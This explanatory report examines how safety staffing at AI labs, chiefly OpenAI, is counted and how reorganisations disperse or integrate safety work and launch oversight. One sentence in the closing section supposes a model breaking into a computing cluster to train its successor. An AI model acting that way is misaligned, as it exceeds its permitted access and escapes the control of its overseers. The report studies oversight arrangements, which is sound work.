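Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over Preparedness, is a clearer example of someone leaving safety work. In April 2025 he announced that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI team working on healthcare applications of AI. He had been a manager since 2009, hadn't contributed code for 11 years, and wanted to build things again. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity, but his main work had changed from catastrophic risk to a product, apparently by his own choice.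 He was the second head of Preparedness to move to other work at OpenAI in less than a year.

### Work that moves to other teams

A safety team can also lose a task without losing any people. For example, the practical half of OpenAI's alignment team had concentrated on GPT-4, and other teams took over its work after ChatGPT's success. Leike told Filan that the alignment team had never been the place to turn the models into a polished product. By July 2023, probably more than 100 people were doing the work.

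Suppose the practical half had ten members, a number invented for illustration. The number of people doing its work would then have grown at least tenfold, while the safety team's share of that work fell to zero. A count of safety staff would show no growth, despite the large increase in people who train models to follow instructions.

The gain was real in one respect. A product team has good reason to fix a model that ignores instructions, but less reason to study what happens when people can no longer check a model's work. Leike expected RLHF to fail at that point because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. Superalignment was responsible for this problem in 2023, but after OpenAI dissolved the team, the research that continued also passed to other teams.

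OpenAI's own count of safety staff probably leaves out most of the people who took over practical alignment. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports how Zico Kolter described the company's safety groups in May 2026, during Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, listed safety systems, preparedness, alignment, investigations, and a model policy team that writes the rules for how models should behave. He did not include ordinary product teams, although Leike had estimated three years earlier that more than 100 people worked on practical alignment alone.

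The 200 were about 2% of OpenAI's staff, judging by the LinkedIn-based figures in the early tally of "Pacing the Frontier" signatures. This is a count at one moment, so calculating a net change would require an earlier count that used the same definition.

Even an accurate total would give little information about who had left. The three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 made up only about 1.5% of a group of 200, but one of them, Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR. A new hire couldn't quickly replace his knowledge of the METR investigation.

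### Teams that break up

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved its seven employees to other teams. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, though The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor. Promoting that mission is different from researching how to make a model follow its developers' intentions, so Mission Alignment may not have been a safety team in the sense used here. Kolter still listed a separate alignment team three months later. It would therefore be wrong to record the change as the end of alignment research at OpenAI, or even as a loss of seven alignment researchers.

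The break-up of a team can also lead to resignations later. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left by August, Axios reported. The same thing may have happened after earlier break-ups. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and the company absorbed his AGI Readiness team into other departments. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of that year after the company had disbanded two safety teams, Courthouse News reports. The order of events doesn't prove that the break-ups caused her to leave, but a count made in the week of a reorganisation would record people like her as reassigned and miss their later resignations.

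### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in the same words to The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial on 18 August.

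Both sides describe the same division of responsibility, so they disagree mostly about what counts as a team. OpenAI can call the people responsible for each risk a team because they share a manager, while the newspaper can say the team is gone because its members no longer work in one group.

Press accounts also differ on whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* mentions "staff cuts", but The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If The Next Web is right, the number of people who left safety work depends entirely on what the team's former members do now.

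Moves like Scandinaro's can be hard to classify. He stayed at OpenAI and began working on the implications of AI that improves itself, which The Next Web describes as a narrower job. But self-improvement is one of the three areas OpenAI listed in its denial, so he may have lost oversight of the other two while still working full time on safety.

OpenAI had split this work across teams before. When Candela's move became public in April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared it, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. By December the company was advertising for a new head, which suggests it wanted a single leader again. It hired Scandinaro in February 2026, and the reported break-up came about six months later.

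The Financial Times report appeared while other leaders were also leaving OpenAI. Axios reported that, within a month, the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy had all left or announced that they would. The loss of several safety leaders that summer therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI was singling out safety. But Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation, which could easily have interrupted their work even if nobody meant to weaken it.

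### How to tell integration from dispersal

In integration, safety work continues inside the teams that build models, whereas in dispersal the former safety staff have new jobs and much of their old work stops. An organisation chart can look the same in both cases, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

| Evidence | Sign of integration | Sign of dispersal | OpenAI's August 2026 statement |
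|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | One person is responsible for each risk | Each team assumes that another is responsible | Named Jain, but not the leaders for each area |
| Staff time | Total hours spent on the work hold steady or rise | New duties fill most of the week | No figures |
| Compute | The budget for safety tests moves with the work | Safety tests compete with product experiments | No figures |
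| Authority over launches | The owner can delay a launch or appeal above the product team | The owner can only advise | Not described |

The number of people working on safety can stay the same while the time spent on it falls. Suppose a lab moves ten people who work full time on catastrophic risk to product teams, where they spend 30% of their time on it. The lab can still say that ten people work on catastrophic risk, but their combined time on it now equals that of three full-time staff.

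Ownership can be unclear even when there is a central team. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". The employee also couldn't tell who was working on a promise or whether OpenAI had kept it. Keeping Preparedness together might not have solved this problem, and a published list of owners might have helped whether or not the team stayed together.

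Some of the authority over OpenAI's launches doesn't depend on whether Preparedness exists. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter's four-person committee can halt a release or ask for a delay until the company has taken particular precautions. California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its corporate structure in 2025. Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used this authority.

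The committee depends on staff to report their findings. A single Preparedness team could present one assessment of a model, but several area leaders may each present their own, and someone has to combine them. Employees also need a way to reach the committee if they disagree with their managers. The three researchers dismissed in October had already lost their jobs when they addressed their letter to the committee, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

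The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the danger first. This test is useful but slow, and a year without a pause could mean either that the company had no dangerous model or that nobody had the authority to stop one.

### Moves at other labs

Anthropic's temporary reassignment in the spring of 2026 produced large moves both into and out of safety work, because most teams were free to return to their earlier work by early summer. A count in May would have shown a large gain, which might have shrunk considerably by August. Anthropic had planned for these people to return, so their leaving doesn't suggest that it was losing interest in safety. But adding the spring arrivals to those announced in November, without subtracting the people who went back, overestimates the growth.

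Anthropic has also gained safety researchers from OpenAI (Leike and, briefly, Schulman) and lost others to Google DeepMind (Nanda) and OpenAI (Scandinaro). DeepMind has also tried to recruit from inside Google, with Varma appealing to engineers there to join its safety work.

Some departures cannot be classified without knowing the person's main task when they left. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, both testified about the dangers of AI to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Such views are not enough to count Coxon or Turner as a loss to safety work, because people on capabilities teams can also hold them, as the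 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" showed.

The Next Web reports that at least seven OpenAI researchers moved to Meta in 2025. A move would have changed the size of a safety team at one or both companies only if the researcher did safety work before or after it.

### Spreading knowledge or diluting responsibility

People who leave a safety team may do some good in their new jobs. A former Preparedness researcher on a reasoning team, for example, might notice that a new training method makes the model's chain of thought harder to read, and object before the team adopts it. The Next Web points out that many security organisations have also moved specialists into the teams that build systems, and that they considered this an improvement. Safety researchers can also benefit from closer contact with other teams. Leike told Filan that he needed other teams at OpenAI to tell him whether his methods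 helped with real models.

The net effect of a move out of safety work depends a lot on where the person goes. A safety researcher who joins a reasoning team can use what they know about dangerous models every week. Candela probably had fewer chances to do so on a healthcare team, although he could have warned colleagues about risks in their product.

The main argument against spreading people out is that nobody may be responsible for the total risk. Suppose three experts separately assess a model's cyber, biological and self-improvement risks, and each puts the chance of serious harm in their own area at 4%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is about 11.5%. A company that refuses to launch when the total risk is above 10% should hold the model back, but each expert sees only 4% and approves it. Some risks also fall into more than one area. A model that breaks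 into a computing cluster to train its successor is both a cyber risk and a self-improvement risk, and each expert might leave it to the other.

A shared manager such as Jain could prevent both mistakes by combining the assessments. She would need to see the experts' estimates, including ones inconvenient to their own teams, and be able to act on the total.

Commercial pressure makes this harder. Leike described to Filan a company that could earn a billion dollars a week from a new model that a few experts were still worried about. The company waits two weeks, but the experts' checks remain inconclusive, so somebody has to ask for a third. The head of a central safety team is the obvious person to do it, because asking is part of the job. An expert inside the product team would have to ask their own manager to give up the money.

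The case for spreading safety staff across other teams is therefore strongest for problems that customers notice, such as a chatbot that ignores instructions. Product teams will keep working on these after the safety team has gone, as OpenAI's did with practical alignment. Catastrophic risks are different because a product can sell well until one of them causes harm. For these, a lab could move specialists into the teams that build models, but it should give one named person enough staff to check their work and the authority to delay a launch.
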